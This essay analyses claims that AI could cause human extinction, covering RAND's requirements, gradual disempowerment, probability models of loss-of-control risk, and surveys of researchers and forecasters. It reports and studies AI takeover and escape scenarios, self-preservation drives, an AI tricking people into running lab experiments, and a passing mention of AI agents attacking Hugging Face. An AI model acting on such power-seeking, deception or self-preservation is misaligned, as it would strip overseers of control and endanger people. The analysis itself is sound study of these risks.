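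Marcus is right that people who predict extinction should explain how it would happen. Saying that the attacker will be very clever doesn't explain how billions of people would die, including those in the most remote places. But RAND's researchers, who have no attachment to the doomsday view, did look for an explanation, and they could not rule out extinction. The claim in Marcus's title is also limited to the years up to 2030. He doesn't think that machines are superintelligent yet, but presumes that they will be one day.

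In an earlier post, Marcus pointed to human resilience, noting that people are resourceful and live all over the globe, and that COVID-19 killed only about one in a thousand of them. The first two points are strong, but the comparison with COVID-19 is weaker because nobody was directing the virus towards the people it had missed.

The oncologist Vinay Prasad argues that to kill everyone, an AI would need a virus both deadlier and more contagious than existing ones. It would then have to stop the virus from evolving, because mutants that spread faster and kill less often would tend to replace it. His example is Omicron, the coronavirus variant that displaced its more dangerous predecessors from late 2021.

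Specialists in the evolution of disease would accept only part of this. Biologists used to teach that germs generally become milder because a germ gains nothing by killing its host. In 1982 Roy Anderson and Robert May replaced that idea with a trade-off: natural selection favours the strain that spreads best, which may be milder or deadlier. The Alpha and Delta variants of the coronavirus spread faster than the strains they replaced and also appear to have caused more severe illness. Omicron was milder than Delta, but it seemed even milder than it was because so many people already had some immunity from vaccines or earlier infections.

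In the best-documented case, the Australian government released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Somewhat less deadly strains took over within a few years, as Prasad would expect, but the most common of these still killed most infected rabbits. The rabbits survived as a species and gradually became more resistant. Evolution therefore doesn't reliably make a virus harmless, although the rabbits' survival fits the wider point that a very deadly disease can leave many survivors.

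Prasad also doubts that success in mathematics will carry over to biology. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, similarly told Scripps News that designing an organism is like building with Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole model collapse. If it were easy, he said, designing drugs would be easy too. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replied that people already ask AI systems which laboratory experiments to run, so a much cleverer system might trick someone into doing the work for it. That would let a system without hands get experiments done, but designing an organism would still be difficult because experiments fail and take time whoever proposes them.

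### An adversary that keeps trying

The most important reply to arguments from resilience is that an AI trying to kill everyone, unlike a natural epidemic, could search for survivors. The RAND team accepted that a capable adversary might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill everybody. They added that a collapsed society would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so extinction might follow even if an attack left enough people to rebuild.

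Communities that survived a first attack might still be destroyed by later ones. Suppose that 1,000 isolated communities survive the first attack, and that each later attack destroys nine-tenths of those remaining. After one more attack there are 100 communities, then 10, then 1, and a fourth would probably leave none. These numbers are invented, and the success rate would probably fall over time, because the last communities would be the hardest to find.

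To carry on for that long, the AI would have to manage without the people who, as Richards and colleagues pointed out, supply its energy and chips. If it waited until robots could replace them, people would first have to automate most of the economy, which would probably take many years. Extinction within a few years is therefore much harder to believe than extinction after machines had long been in charge.

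People who expect a quick end usually answer that a superintelligence would invent new technology to replace human workers. Vermeer mentions one such suggestion, nanotechnology, which means building machines on the scale of molecules. Soares told Scripps News that a self-improving system might create its own life forms in an automated laboratory. If either worked, RAND's requirement that an AI survive without human help would be easier to meet. Neither exists yet, so this argument is no stronger than the reasons for expecting such an invention.

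Soares would also reject RAND's first requirement, that the AI must want people dead. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, he said people would "die as a side effect" of an AI's use of resources, a view Muehlhauser shares. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, this is one of the three explicit premises of the book Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. RAND studied methods an attacker would have to choose deliberately, but an industry run by machines might take over farmland, or heat the planet with its waste energy, without any plan to kill.

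This scenario requires an industry large enough to leave no room for people anywhere, but no intention to kill. It too would come after a loss of control. By then, the survival of a few million people might take very little of the machines' resources, so a system that cared about humans even slightly could leave them some land. Again, whether it cared would depend on alignment, and hardly at all on how numerous or resilient people were.

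### Whether anyone can check the claim

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims have to be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible observation could prove them wrong. Otherwise, she told Scripps News, they resemble religious arguments. Vermeer, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, similarly called predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each rests on "critical untestable assumptions" about how events would unfold.

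The claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find *some* way to kill everyone is hard to refute, for the reason Brooks gave when he warned against imagining magic. RAND's hypothesis was easier to test, because a single good scenario would have disproved it. Sceptics can make uncheckable claims too, since only extinction would disprove the claim that no AI could ever kill everyone. Prasad acknowledges this when he jokes that it would be hard to rub it in if he were wrong, because he would be dead.

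A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that they do not, "and perhaps cannot", conclusively settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. That seems correct for superintelligence in general, but people can check many of the smaller claims that a particular forecast depends on. Scripps News draws a comparison with Musk's aim of putting people on Mars within "5 to 7 years", where reporters can ask whether SpaceX has a working vehicle or a lander. Anyone who gives a date for extinction could similarly say which machines would keep the power stations running and whether those machines exist. Extinction by 2030 becomes less likely if robots can't run one power station for a year without human help. Even if they can, AI has met only one of RAND's four requirements.

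### Losing control gradually

So far the argument has been about an attack or a takeover, which Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, would call a *decisive* risk. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts this with an *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can't recover from a shock. Her example combines manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights. None would destroy civilisation alone, but together they might leave people so divided and so dependent on fragile systems that society would collapse after a large cyberattack it could otherwise have survived.

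*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a research centre on international security at Stanford University, likens AI to nuclear winter more than to nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities blocks the sun and harvests fail, so people far from any explosion go hungry months later. CISAC criticises the 2023 extinction statement for encouraging people to picture only sudden, direct destruction.

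*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without an attack or a collapse. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies depend less on their staff, and governments can raise money from businesses run by machines. People could still vote and own property, but institutions would have less to lose by ignoring them. Losing influence in one area would also weaken people's influence in others, for instance when companies that no longer need workers spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them.

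This could happen without superintelligence and without any system trying to seize power. Woodhouse, in *The Slow Way*, points out that AI agents would have vast advantages in the labour market even if none was smarter than an average person. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told him, "We're not on track to solve it."

The history of oil partly supports the mechanism. Political scientists have long argued that governments living on oil revenue instead of taxes have less reason to listen to their citizens. But Norway has grown rich on oil and remains a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions were well established before it found oil. People may keep their influence after governments stop needing them if they set up strong rules beforehand. If AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, people will have time to write such rules, but each loss of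 influence may be too small to provoke resistance.

Neither account has to end in extinction. The collapse Kasirzadeh describes could be irreversible and still leave survivors, and the main outcome in *Gradual Disempowerment* is that people permanently lose their influence. Both would be existential catastrophes. Extinction would require a further stage, in which people could no longer obtain food, land or energy because machines had more profitable uses for those resources, and nobody with power chose to provide for the people who went without. That is conceivable, but there is less evidence for it than for the earlier stages.

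Horse numbers show how far such a decline can go without reaching zero. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920. Once tractors and lorries could do their work more cheaply, the number fell to about 3 million by 1960. Horses survived because enough people enjoyed riding them and were willing to pay for their feed.

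## Calculating the risk and what it would justify

To turn an argument with several uncertain steps into a probability, forecasters estimate how likely each step is *if all the earlier steps have happened*, and then multiply the estimates. For three steps A, B and C:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

Suppose there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow and an 80% chance that rain would stop a cricket match. The chance that rain stops the match is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. Someone who instead multiplied 50% by the overall chance that the match is stopped, say 45%, would get about 23%, which is too low because the match is much more likely to be stopped if it rains.

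### Carlsmith's six premises

In April 2021 Carlsmith split the loss-of-control argument into six premises and estimated how likely each was to come true by 2070.

| Premise | Probability if the earlier ones hold | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford AI that outperforms the best humans at powerful tasks, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
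| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Doubling any one factor doubles the result, so someone who puts the third premise at 80% gets 10.3%. Certainty about the first two premises would raise the total only to 9.9%. A sceptic needs to cast strong doubt on just one premise, since cutting any single factor to 1% brings the total below 0.2%. Raising a single factor to 100% would bring the total to 12.8% at most.

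In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. The note gives no new values for the factors, but adding only eight percentage points to each of the first five would raise the estimate to 10.3%.

He did not claim much precision. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He worried that very specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that the friends and colleagues he discussed AI with most were far more concerned about it than most people. But he regarded 5% as a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power even if some of his premises were false. He also left out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power for themselves.

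### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask what could save humanity. They list four possibilities:

1. Science proves too hard, and nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI.
2. Humanity bans the research.
3. Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
4. Some systems have destructive goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off.

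They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese. Disaster must pass through a hole in every slice, so the probability of doom is the chance that all four safeguards fail. Each estimate again assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. They invented several characters with different opinions to show how much the answer can vary.

| Character | Science too hard | Ban | Safe goals | Detection | Probability of doom |
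|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist considers each safeguard nine times as likely to work as the pessimist does, and their estimates of doom differ by a factor of 6,561 (9⁴). The paper mistakenly applies this factor to their estimates of *survival*, which are 99.99% and 34.4% and differ by a factor of less than three.

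Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is too confident and that the chance of doom is at least 5%. They argue that even someone who is 80% sure that science or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI must be at least 75% sure of surviving such AI to keep the total at or below 5%, since 20% × 25% = 5%. They call this a strong commitment, but many people who expect alignment to succeed would readily accept 75%, so the main result of the calculation is that they have to defend that figure.

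Their definition of doom also includes outcomes other than extinction, such as a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, or a world where AI is so dominant that people can't make meaningful choices about their lives. And they consider the next few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith stopped at 2070. So although the moderate optimist's 6.25% is close to Carlsmith's 5%, the two figures are estimates of different risks.

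### How the layout steers the answer

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) use four factors but allow two routes to disaster. The first factor, *p*₁, is the probability that someone builds AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and *p*₂ is the probability that such AI then takes over the important decisions. *p*₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start. If they don't, *p*₄ is the probability that the AI is not *corrigible*, meaning that its goals can't be corrected when they later turn out to be harmful.

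p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

Someone who puts every factor at 50% gets a total of about 19%, with 12.5% from the first route and 6.25% from the second. Very different opinions can lead to nearly the same total. Someone else who is certain that such AI will arrive but gives a takeover only a 30% chance, with *p*₃ at 30% and *p*₄ at 50%, gets 19.5%. The second person has much more reason to work on preventing a takeover, because she thinks people can probably do it.

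A person who has no idea about these questions might answer "50%" to each. Her p(doom) would then depend entirely on the choice of questions.

| Layout | When catastrophe happens | p(doom) with every answer at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, six premises | All six are true | 1.6% |
| Cappelen and colleagues | All four safeguards fail | 6.25% |
| Carlsmith, shorter version | All three premises are true | 12.5% |
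| Growiec and Prettner | AI arrives, takes over, and has bad goals or can't be corrected | 19% |
| An invented list of four things that must all go right | Any one of them goes wrong | 94% |

The last layout reverses the second. In one, any single success saves humanity, while in the other, any single failure dooms it. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, which builds on Carlsmith's premises, reports that people who discussed the model thought his layout was biased towards optimism, but did not think that switching to one biased towards pessimism would fix this. They also recommended giving the model's result only as much weight as evidence from outside it, such as market interest rates, which they thought pointed to a lower risk.

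In *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe*, Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, points out that unforeseen futures count as safe in Carlsmith's layout and as doom in the survival layout. Overlooking a route to disaster therefore makes Carlsmith's figure too low, and overlooking a route to survival makes the other figure too high. Dung recommends using both, with Carlsmith's figure as a lower bound and the survival figure as an upper bound. If the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, at least one estimate would have to be wrong.

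Humanity might also survive if many powerful AI systems, none of them under human control, stopped one another from taking over. Cappelen and colleagues replied that they would gladly add this as a fifth possibility. If the moderate optimist gave it 50% too, her estimate of the risk would halve to 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare this to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. Someone who has considered illness, a better party and a missing babysitter has covered most reasons for staying away. The analogy is weak because people know these reasons from experience, which they lack for a civilisation's encounter with a superintelligence.

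Assuming doom from the start also changes who seems to have to explain their position. Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that people usually begin by assuming that humanity will continue and ask what could end it, whereas in the survival layout they assume destruction and ask what could prevent it. Neither assumption is evidence, and someone with good estimates for every step should get the same answer from both.

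### When the same doubt affects every step

The steps are rarely independent, because a single mistaken belief can make someone wrong about all of them. Suppose a forecaster considers six steps and thinks AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. She gives each step a 90% chance if control is hard and a 30% chance if it is easy.

Under the first theory the total risk is 0.9⁶, or 53%, and under the second it is 0.3⁶, or 0.07%. Given her beliefs, the right answer is the average of those two, about 27%. Using her average of 60% for each of the six steps would give 0.6⁶, or about 5%, but she doesn't believe that every step has a 60% chance.

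The multiplication rule also gives 27% if she uses it correctly. After the first step happens, she should consider the first theory more likely, since it predicted the step with more confidence. Her probability for the second step rises to 75%, and then to 84%, 88%, 89% and 90% for the others:

0.60 × 0.75 × 0.84 × 0.88 × 0.89 × 0.90 ≈ 27%

The same effect appears in the survival layout. Someone who can't decide between the strong optimist and the pessimist gives each safeguard a 50% chance on average, just like the moderate optimist. But her risk of doom is the average of 0.01% and 65.6%, or about 33%, not 6.25%, because she thinks that if one safeguard fails, the others are more likely to fail too. In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the paper, Grossi (2025) makes the more general point that what he calls "linear" models of risk have philosophical limits.

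A forecaster's estimate also depends on how she averages her theories. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates put the best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%, and thought we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%. He combined many simulated forecasts with a *geometric mean*, which multiplies the values and then takes a root, so small values pull it down sharply. The ordinary average of 90% and 0.1% is about 45%, but the geometric mean is 3%.

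A reader's comment on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, summarised the results as a 33.2% chance that the risk is below 1% and a 7.6% chance that it is above 35%. The cases above 35% alone contribute more than 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the overall probability of catastrophe, so if these figures are right, 1.6% must be too low. Bates could still be right that the risk is *probably* small, but the overall probability also includes the unlikely cases in which the risk is large.

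### Too many steps or too few

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* argues that people can make almost anything look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. Its example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump at most a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four, and Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put his chance at 75%, and he won the nomination.

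According to Arbital, people tend to make several mistakes together. They underestimate how much they would change their minds if the early stages happened. They forget that some stages are optional. Silver's last stage, for example, proved unnecessary when Trump won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the convention. People also avoid assigning very high probabilities, so each extra stage lowers the overall probability, and a sceptic will be tempted to add more stages.

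Yudkowsky regards the method as hopeless. His post *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* also criticised the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who had used the method to estimate the chance that future doctors could revive people frozen after death (cryonics). Kaufman replied that he had avoided one of the alleged mistakes because all his probabilities were conditional on the earlier stages.

Yudkowsky overstates the problem with multiplying probabilities. The multiplication rule is a theorem, and one surprising nomination is only a single example. The rule gives bad answers when people put bad estimates into it, but people can also misjudge the final probability when they guess it directly. Carlsmith responded to the criticism by rewriting his argument with three premises instead of six. He put them at 65%, 35% and 20%, and the product was again about 5%. He admitted that this was a limited check, because he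 was already used to thinking in terms of the original six.

He also warned of the opposite mistake of using so few premises that they hide necessary steps. The last of the three premises is that misaligned systems will disempower humanity badly enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Someone who overlooks how much has to happen for that to be true might give it a probability of 50% instead of 20%, which would raise the overall probability from about 5% to 11%.

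Headlines about extinction often leave out the step from existential catastrophe to extinction. Carlsmith's 5% is for an existential catastrophe, which people might survive. To estimate the chance that AI kills everyone, he would need a seventh factor, the probability of extinction if humanity loses power. If that factor were 50%, the total would fall to 2.6%, and at 10% it would fall to 0.5%. The last survivors would be hard to kill, which is a reason to keep the factor well below 100%.

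A long list of possible disasters can also exaggerate a risk. If twenty independent routes to extinction each have a 3% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is 46%. Few people would object to any single 3% estimate, but if the correct figure for each were 0.3%, the combined chance would be only 6%.

### What a 1% risk would mean

About eight billion people are alive, so a 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths:

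0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

In this example, either everyone dies or nobody does. The expected number of deaths, 80 million, is the average of those two outcomes weighted by their probabilities, not a prediction that 80 million people will die. Governments use similar averages when they decide whether a crash barrier is worth its cost.

Regulators also limit risks directly. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most an industry should normally impose on a member of the public, and expects companies to reduce the risk further where they reasonably can. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying in it equals the risk of extinction.

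| Stated risk of extinction | Average risk per year | Compared with the British limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1% in a century | 1 in 10,000 | About the same |
| 5% in 50 years | 1 in 1,000 | About 10 times higher |
| 10% in a decade | 1 in 100 | About 100 times higher |

The British figure concerns one person's risk, and regulators are stricter about accidents that kill many people at once. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims for a reactor's core to be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and most such accidents would kill few people or none. A failure that would destroy an airliner should occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. By these standards, even a 1% risk of extinction per century would be far too high for any ordinary industry.

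Aircraft engineers can support their risk figures with tests of parts and records of past failures. Nobody has such records for superintelligence, so a regulator who demanded them would have reason to refuse permission if the company had to show that its product is safe, but reason to allow the product if the regulator had to show that it is dangerous.

### Pascal's mugging

Relying on expected deaths can also lead to absurd decisions. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a problem he called *Pascal's mugging*, after Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternal happiness made it sensible to believe in God. A stranger demands five dollars and says that he will otherwise use magic powers to kill ten quadrillion people. His victim thinks there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. That is still 10,000 expected deaths, so she should apparently pay. If she lowers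 the probability, he can threaten more people.

Critics see the same pattern in some arguments about AI. Philosophers who count future generations may say that extinction would prevent ten quadrillion lives. A donation that reduced the risk by one part in a trillion would then be worth 10,000 lives, more than almost any hospital could save with the money. But nobody can measure a change that small, and the donation might just as easily increase the risk by the same amount, for example by helping pay to train someone who later builds a dangerous system.

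The objection doesn't apply to everyone who worries about AI. Carlsmith's 5% estimate isn't tiny, and people insure their homes against fires that are much less likely than that in any year. A risk of 1% or more means at least 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, which would be enough to justify action without counting the enormous number of people who might live in the future.

But a made-up estimate of 1% is no better justified than a made-up estimate of one in a trillion. The victim in the story should refuse mainly because the stranger has given her no evidence, not because the probability is small. Engineers rightly take a one in a million chance of failure seriously if their tests support it. Anyone who uses an estimate of AI risk to demand expensive policies should therefore be able to defend each of its factors.

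### The cost of going without

Stopping AI would also lead to deaths if it prevented AI from curing diseases. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to about 60 million deaths, not far below the 80 million expected deaths from a 1% risk of extinction. The one-tenth figure is invented. The delay would also prevent all 80 million expected deaths only if it removed the risk entirely. If it halved the risk, it would prevent 40 million expected deaths, fewer than the 60 million it would cause.

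Growiec and Prettner ask how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. They imagine a planner who wants what is best for everyone, choosing between two futures. Without an AI takeover, the economy grows by 1.75% a year. With one, it might grow by 30% a year, but everyone might die immediately. They assume the planner discounts future welfare by about 3% a year.

The answer depends on how much happier people become as they get richer. Growiec and Prettner measure this with a number θ (theta), which also describes how much people dislike risk:

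Welfare = (C^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

C is consumption as a multiple of what a person needs to survive. When θ is 1, welfare is the logarithm of C and has no upper limit. When θ is 1.5, welfare can never exceed 2. Suppose people consume 100 times what they need to survive, and AI would raise this to 10,000 times. With θ at 1, their welfare would double from 4.6 to 9.2, so the gamble would be worthwhile at any risk of extinction below 50%. With θ at 1.5, their welfare would rise only from 1.8 to 1.98, so the gamble would be worthwhile only at a risk below about 9%.

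In the full model, the difference is much larger.

| θ | Highest risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

The paper's text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but its table lists a probability of 0.0028, which is 0.28%. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individual behavior find such values. They conclude that even a low probability of catastrophe justifies substantial spending on safety.

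They also advise caution because economists estimate θ from choices about money, and nobody knows whether it describes how people feel about the end of humanity. Discounting also leads to strange results. With θ at 1, the planner would accept *certain* extinction if it came at least 42 years after the takeover, because she cares less about later generations than about growth now. With θ at 1.5, it would have to come at least 196 years after. The model supports the claim that the answer depends on values more strongly than it supports any particular limit.

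### Whether a policy would lower the risk

To justify a policy, its supporters have to show how much it would change the risk, not just that the risk is high. Cutting the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9% would prevent eight million expected deaths, and so would cutting it from 1% to 0.9%.

A policy may also improve one step and make another worse. Suppose that a law requiring careful research lowered Carlsmith's third factor from 40% to 30%. The total would fall from 5.1% to 3.9%. But if the law also drove development to less careful companies abroad and so raised the fourth factor from 65% to 90%, the total would be 5.3%, slightly above the original 5.1%.

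Cappelen and colleagues find similar conflicts between their routes to survival. If humanity's best hope is to detect and switch off dangerous systems, governments should try hard to prevent accidents, perhaps by licensing AI models before release. If the best hope is a ban, a frightening accident might finally persuade governments to agree to one. Licensing that prevented small accidents could then remove the warning that would have prevented a larger one. They think campaigners should be ready to press for a ban after an accident, but they don't suggest causing one. If survival depends on living peacefully with AI systems that have their own goals, people may need to give those systems rights instead of trying to dominate them.

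Cappelen and colleagues point out that if unrest over lost jobs led Europe to ban AI development, the United States and China might continue and gain an economic lead, which would make joining the ban less attractive. The researchers know of no good example of concern about jobs permanently stopping automation throughout a field, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

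Vredenburgh points out that the *precautionary principle*, which might seem to avoid these calculations, works badly when a danger builds slowly. Under one version of the principle, decision-makers should reject any policy with a high enough likelihood of very serious harm, but no single development in a slow build-up raises the risk by much. A regulator who judged each new AI model separately could find that it added only 0.01% to the risk of catastrophe and approve it. After 500 such approvals, the total risk would be almost 5%.

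## What experts and forecasters estimate

Researchers have also asked people how likely they think AI is to cause extinction or a comparable disaster. The typical answer has ranged from below 1% to 25%, depending on the group and the question.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it emailed about 20,000 people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal the year before, and 2,778 replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that participants received one of three questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

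| Cause and period in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The median is the middle answer. The mean, or average, is three times as high in the first row because a minority gave very high figures. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But all three questions also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive, so their figure for extinction alone would presumably have been lower.

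The answers in the last row are inconsistent with those in the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause the disaster, so a disaster from loss of control can't be more likely than one from AI advances in general. Different people answered the two questions, but AI Impacts assigned them at random, and the 3.2-point difference between the means is unlikely to be due to chance. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine, as it did when YouGov asked the public about nuclear weapons.

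The format of the question mattered too. AI Impacts asked participants to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". On average, they gave the worst outcome 9%. Because they were assuming very capable machines, we would expect a figure higher than 16.2%. The figure may be lower because people give each outcome less when they have to divide 100% among several. On the same question, 68% of participants thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

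Grace and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They mention a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but they too gave contradictory answers about timing. They gave a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every *task* by 2047, but did not give the same odds for every *occupation* until 2116.

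Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, and *Scientific American* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. To limit such bias, AI Impacts described the subject only vaguely in its invitations and offered participants $50. About 40% of participants gave extinction or something similarly bad at least a 10% chance. In a discussion below *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Paul Christiano calculated that if worried researchers were three times as likely to reply as the others, the true share would be about 20%. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, has since answered other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and says that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

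### Changes since 2016

In the first survey, in 2016, researchers gave a median 5% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). The median was still 5% in 2023, even though ChatGPT had appeared and researchers expected very capable machines 14 years sooner than in 2016.

AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10%. The mean was 18.3%, only about two points higher than in 2023. The small rise in the mean is a better guide to how much opinion moved, because people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and the median can jump from one to the other when fairly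 few people change their minds.

Across all three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance and 26% gave at least 25%. The response rate had fallen to 10%. Portfolio adds that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found researchers to survey. The researchers also responded more than a year and a half before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so their answers don't reflect any reaction to the attack.

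Researchers who take extinction seriously may still worry more about other things, as voters do. In the December 2024 survey, 83% of respondents said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when asked an open-ended question. Someone could put the risk of extinction at 10% and still spend more time worrying about fake videos, which already exist.

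Some higher estimates are for disasters much smaller than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over several rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. The study's examples of catastrophe were more than a million deaths, or about one person in 8,000, and more than $100 billion in losses, which need not involve any deaths. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* compares this result with Hinton's 10% for the death of all humans and calls it less alarming, which is true of the outcome but not of the probability.

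### "Tools" and "agents"

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) investigated why the answers differ so much. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had written conference papers, and 111 replied. He asked how far they agreed with nine statements, rather than asking for a probability.

Their answers fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others saw AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected advanced systems to develop self-preservation drives. These beliefs closely match the disputed premises about long-term goals, power-seeking and correction in the loss-of-control argument. Across the whole sample, 51% expected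 self-preservation drives to emerge, and 35% thought people could always turn a system off.

Respondents disagreed less about what to do. Although 43% thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the sample must have held both views.

Field also found that the least worried participants knew least about the theory of AI safety, and he suggests that explaining the basic concepts would improve communication. Understanding the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may go and read about them, and a survey taken at one moment can't distinguish the two. Safety researchers made up only 9% of the sample, about ten people, and most of them came from an AI safety fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

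One of his figures needs correcting. According to the paper's summary, only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that most goals would give an AI reason to seek power or survive. But a table in the same paper shows that 63% had either never heard of it or had heard of it and knew no more. At least 37% must therefore have heard of it, so 21% is too low. Even so, most participants knew little about one of the main ideas in the debate.

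### The forecasting tournament of 2022

Knowing how AI works doesn't make someone good at predicting how it will affect the world. A *superforecaster* is a person with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, usually about events within a year or so, such as elections and wars. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting, brought superforecasters together with subject experts in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

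The 169 participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers mixed the teams, and finally each team read another team's forecasts and arguments. Participants could win money for accurate forecasts and for persuasive explanations.

Rewarding accurate forecasts for 2100 would mean waiting decades, and nobody would survive to collect a reward for correctly predicting extinction. For the distant questions, the organisers therefore rewarded people who could predict what *other* participants would say. If everyone expects the others to think carefully, the best strategy is to think carefully too. But the method also rewards knowing the other group's prejudices, and it can't correct an error that everyone shares.

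In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left, so these figures include some disasters from which the species might recover. Individuals differed far more than the groups. Even without the highest and lowest 5% of answers, estimates ranged from less than one in a million to 37%, and that range excludes seven people who answered exactly zero.

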